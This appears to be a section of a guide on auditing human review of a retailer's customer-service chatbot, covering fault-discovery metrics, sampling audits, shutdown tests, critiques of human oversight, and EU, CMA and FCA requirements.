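The outdated returns article began to mislead customers on 12 May. Suppose a reviewer flagged the error on 11 June, an editor withdrew the article the next day, and the retailer emailed the affected customers between 13 and 19 June. Suppose also that the retailer recorded 20 serious faults over the past year, meaning faults that triggered a lookback under its written rule.

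| Measure | How to count it | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| First wrong answer to discovery | Days until someone at the retailer recognises the error | 30 days |
| Discovery to repair | Days until customers stop getting the wrong answer | 1 day |
| Discovery to notice | Days until half of the customers the retailer can reach have a message | 4 days |
| Serious faults the retailer found first | Share that its own checks found before a customer complained | 12 of 20 (60%) |
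| Serious faults that returned | Share that reappeared within 90 days of the repair | 3 of 20 (15%) |

Thirty days is a bad result. At the even split's sampling rate, reviewers should have reached an example within about two days on average and read about 16 by 11 June. An auditor should find those conversations and ask why reviewers passed them. Perhaps nobody added the new rule to the policy archive until 9 June, so reviewers compared the answers with the old rule. In that case, reading more conversations wouldn't have helped, and the retailer should instead update the archive before any new policy takes effect.

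The average time taken to discover a fault can mislead because it leaves out faults that nobody has found. If a better LLM judge finds an error that began two years ago, the average jumps even though the oversight has improved. The retailer should also report the median, the longest time and the number of customers affected.

Repair time should run until the wrong answers stop, not until someone closes the ticket. The time taken to tell customers leaves out those who never hear from the retailer, so it should be reported with the share of misled customers the retailer could tell. The lookback found 900 misled customers and missed an estimated 53. The retailer had contact details for 780 of the 900, so it could tell only about 82% of the estimated 953 misled customers.

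A company can improve the fourth measure by making complaints harder to submit. The measure also ignores faults that neither reviewers nor customers have noticed, but an auditor can estimate how many there are. Suppose the retailer's checks found 14 of the 20 serious faults, complaints revealed 12, and six turned up in both (the checks were first for four of those six). Complaints therefore revealed 6 of the 14 faults that the checks found. If they reveal the same share of all serious faults, the total is:

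14 × 12/6 = 28 faults

That leaves eight faults undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The estimate of undiscovered faults is rough and probably too low, because a fault that affects many customers is likely to turn up in both sources.

With only 20 faults a year, these shares are imprecise. The 95% interval around 60% runs from 39% to 78%, so a rise to 70% next year would be weak evidence of a real change. The share of faults that return also depends on how well the retailer checks its repairs. If nobody reads new conversations after a repair, the retailer will record no returning faults, even if some do return.

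### Audit tests

An auditor should choose the cases to examine, because a manager will naturally offer the ones that went well.

An auditor can check the oversight by redrawing a sample of conversations and marking it again. The auditor first compares the number of conversations on the retailer's list with the number in the chat system's raw log. If the log has 300,000 and the list has 255,000, the retailer may have left out abandoned chats. The software should have stored each conversation's random number and chance of selection, so the auditor can work out which conversations belonged in the sample. The auditor then looks closely at any of those without a verdict, since reviewers may have skipped the longest and most confusing ones.

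The auditor then marks some conversations again without seeing the first verdict. Most should be conversations that reviewers passed, because those contain the missed errors. If 8% of high-stakes conversations contain an error and reviewers miss a quarter of them, about 2% of the conversations they passed will contain one. An auditor who re-marks 200 of these, which takes 20 hours, should find about four errors. Finding 12 would suggest that reviewers miss nearly half. The auditor should get the rules from the people who set them, in case the reviewers' archive is wrong, as it was in May.

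The auditor traces perhaps ten errors from discovery to customer notice, including some that staff closed without a repair. For each one, the auditor asks for the verdict, cause, change, regression test, lookback and message to customers. An email promising a refund doesn't prove that the customer got one, so the auditor should also check the payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that people who review the overall performance of software agents need a record of what the system did, not just of its predictions.

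The auditor can also work backwards from ten complaints, or ten parcels that the warehouse rejected, and check whether the retailer ever recorded the fault behind them. This can reveal faults that nobody wrote down, which a check that starts from recorded errors would miss.

**The auditor should test whether reviewers can stop the chatbot.** On a Saturday evening, the auditor asks the reviewer on duty to switch off generated answers about returns, and times how long it takes. If the only person with permission to switch them off is away for 36 hours, the chatbot will handle about 700 more conversations about returns. The auditor should then send test questions through both the website and the app, because the switch may work in only one of them. Reviewers also need to know that nobody will punish them for a false alarm.

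The auditor should recalculate the reported error rate, which requires the raw counts, weights and sampling method for each month. In the even split, the unweighted rate was 4.7% but the weighted estimate was 2.1%. If the retailer published the first figure in May and the second in June, its error rate would seem to have more than halved even though it had changed nothing.

Some public claims give too little information for this test. In October 2025, DSIT reported "continual improvement" in GOV.UK Chat and said it was "beating industry standards", but didn't give an error rate or name the standards. The Government Digital Service later published accuracy figures, which are more useful.

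### Signs of failure

Some warning signs are visible without a full audit. Most have a possible harmless explanation, so the auditor should check before drawing a conclusion.

| Sign | Possible harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate and review time fall together | The chatbot has improved, and right answers take less time to mark | Whether reviewers still catch planted errors |
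| The sample contains no high-stakes cases | Those questions now go straight to agents | The number of such cases in the full log |
| Findings have no change attached | One repair covered several findings | Whether the same errors still occur |
| Nobody has recalibrated the LLM judge | The chatbot and policies haven't changed | The dates of model, instruction and policy updates |
| Nobody has ever switched off a topic | No error was dangerous enough | The result of the Saturday test |

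Falling review time is particularly deceptive because it makes the figures look better. Suppose reviewers start spending three minutes on each conversation instead of six, and catch 50% of errors instead of 75%. If the true error rate stays at 2%, the measured rate falls from 1.5% to 1%. The retailer would report a third fewer errors and save 50 hours a month, and a manager might reward the team for both.

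Leaving out high-stakes cases has a similar effect. It would cut the reported rate from 2% to 1.3% while hiding 40% of the errors.

It is harder to judge whether oversight works when reviewers find errors but few or no changes follow. Reviewers who find 47 errors a month will record more than 560 in a year, and a handful of repairs might reasonably address most of them. But staff should be able to link each error to a cause, and each cause to a repair or a written decision not to make one.

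### The case against relying on human oversight

Some researchers think that policies requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. They cover tools such as those that help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise an official's freedom to overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" oversight.

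Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people, because people are bad at overseeing algorithms. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. US judges often overruled advice to release defendants, which led to more detention. Training doesn't eliminate automation bias. Part of the difficulty is that organisations adopt algorithms because they outperform people, then ask those same people to check the algorithms.

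Green also argues that, by promising human oversight, these policies make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use and shift the blame to the people operating them. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work.

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) objects that the Act's oversight duty assumes people can oversee algorithms effectively, although studies have found that they do it poorly. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people need to oversee AI agents in advance as well as react to what they do. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, people who have to approve every decision start rubber-stamping under pressure, while reviews of overall performance reveal harm to individuals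 late.

Defenders of oversight reply that overseers don't have to approve each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes an overseer as someone who can intervene without taking part in every decision, and argues that such an overseer can protect people better than someone who merely has to sign off. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) recommends "structured distrust", which means building verification and challenge into every stage and giving people ways to complain and get redress. Both replies explain what good oversight would require, but that doesn't show that organisations usually achieve it.

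### What the criticism means for review after the fact

Green's definition of human oversight covers only judgment made when an algorithm produces a prediction or decision. The criticism therefore applies more directly to the agents who approve refunds above £200 than to reviewers who read old conversations.

Some of the evidence still applies, because reviewers also miss errors. But unlike someone predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, they can look up the returns policy. The retailer can also allow for the errors they miss when it estimates the error rate. If agents approving refunds miss a quarter of the wrong payments, however, the retailer still pays out that money.

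Green also criticises policies that give people a right to human review after an automated decision. Many of those harmed don't know about the right or can't use it, and a remedy can take a long time. Sampling and lookbacks avoid much of this problem because they don't require the customer to act.

The charge of false reassurance applies fully here, because the retailer could advertise that staff read 1,000 conversations a month while its chatbot misled 6,000 customers a month for years. Green argues that if an algorithm needs too many human corrections, the organisation should improve it or stop using it. The retailer could apply this principle by setting a limit in advance. For example, it could stop the chatbot from generating answers on high-stakes topics if the error rate on those topics doesn't fall from 8% to below 5% within six months.

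Green wants government agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. A shop is unlikely to hold a public consultation about its chatbot, but a government department could publish the five measures and its audit results. Green accepts mostly automated decisions, supervised by people, where a decision needs little discretion and rigorous tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy. Most questions about returns need little discretion, but it is hard to argue that tests show the retailer's chatbot is trustworthy when its error rate is 8%.

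Making a senior person responsible can stop managers from blaming reviewers. A reviewer who reads one conversation in 300 can't be responsible for the other 299. In British financial services, the Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) describes the regime as generally robust when AI supports human decisions, but warns that more autonomous AI could make it harder to identify who is responsible. A retailer can apply the same idea by naming as responsible the manager who sets the review budget and can withdraw the chatbot.

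### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on human oversight cover only high-risk systems. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

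These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Most customer service chatbots will remain outside these rules even then. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of Annex III fields. A chatbot that explains a shop's returns policy doesn't fall under any of these, but one that assesses people's entitlement to state benefits might.

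Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, following a written plan. The amendment doesn't give that article a new starting date, but the rules that define high-risk systems start on the postponed dates, so the monitoring duty can have little practical effect before then. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

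The separate duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system covers ordinary chatbots and was not postponed. The amendment gave providers extra time, until 2 December 2026, only to mark AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market before August.

For a British retailer, consumer law matters more. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces it, advises businesses to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review an AI agent's exchanges with customers. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives an example similar to the headphone error, in which an agent handling refunds doesn't always take the shop's extended returns policy into account. The business should quickly correct the agent's instructions or workflow, especially if it deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

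The CMA also warns that a business can mislead customers through what its agent leaves out, and that the business remains responsible even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

The CMA's guidance calls for "a human in the loop", but its examples describe regular review rather than approval of every reply, so reading a sample seems compatible with it. The guidance doesn't specify how many conversations to read or how often, so an auditor has to judge whether the retailer reads enough. How long the retailer takes to discover errors is useful evidence. It would struggle to justify taking 30 days to discover an error that its reviewers had probably read 16 times.

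Banks and insurers must also follow the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s rules. CMS's *Consumer Duty Outcomes Monitoring* explains that firms must monitor whether customers get good outcomes in four areas, including consumer understanding and consumer support. On 27 July 2026, the FCA published a review of how firms do this. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) reports that smaller firms may use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm.

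In October, the FCA added *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervision of firms. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) says the paper is meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI. A small lender with a chatbot could reasonably include the five measures among its indicators, because they show how quickly the lender finds harm and what it does next.
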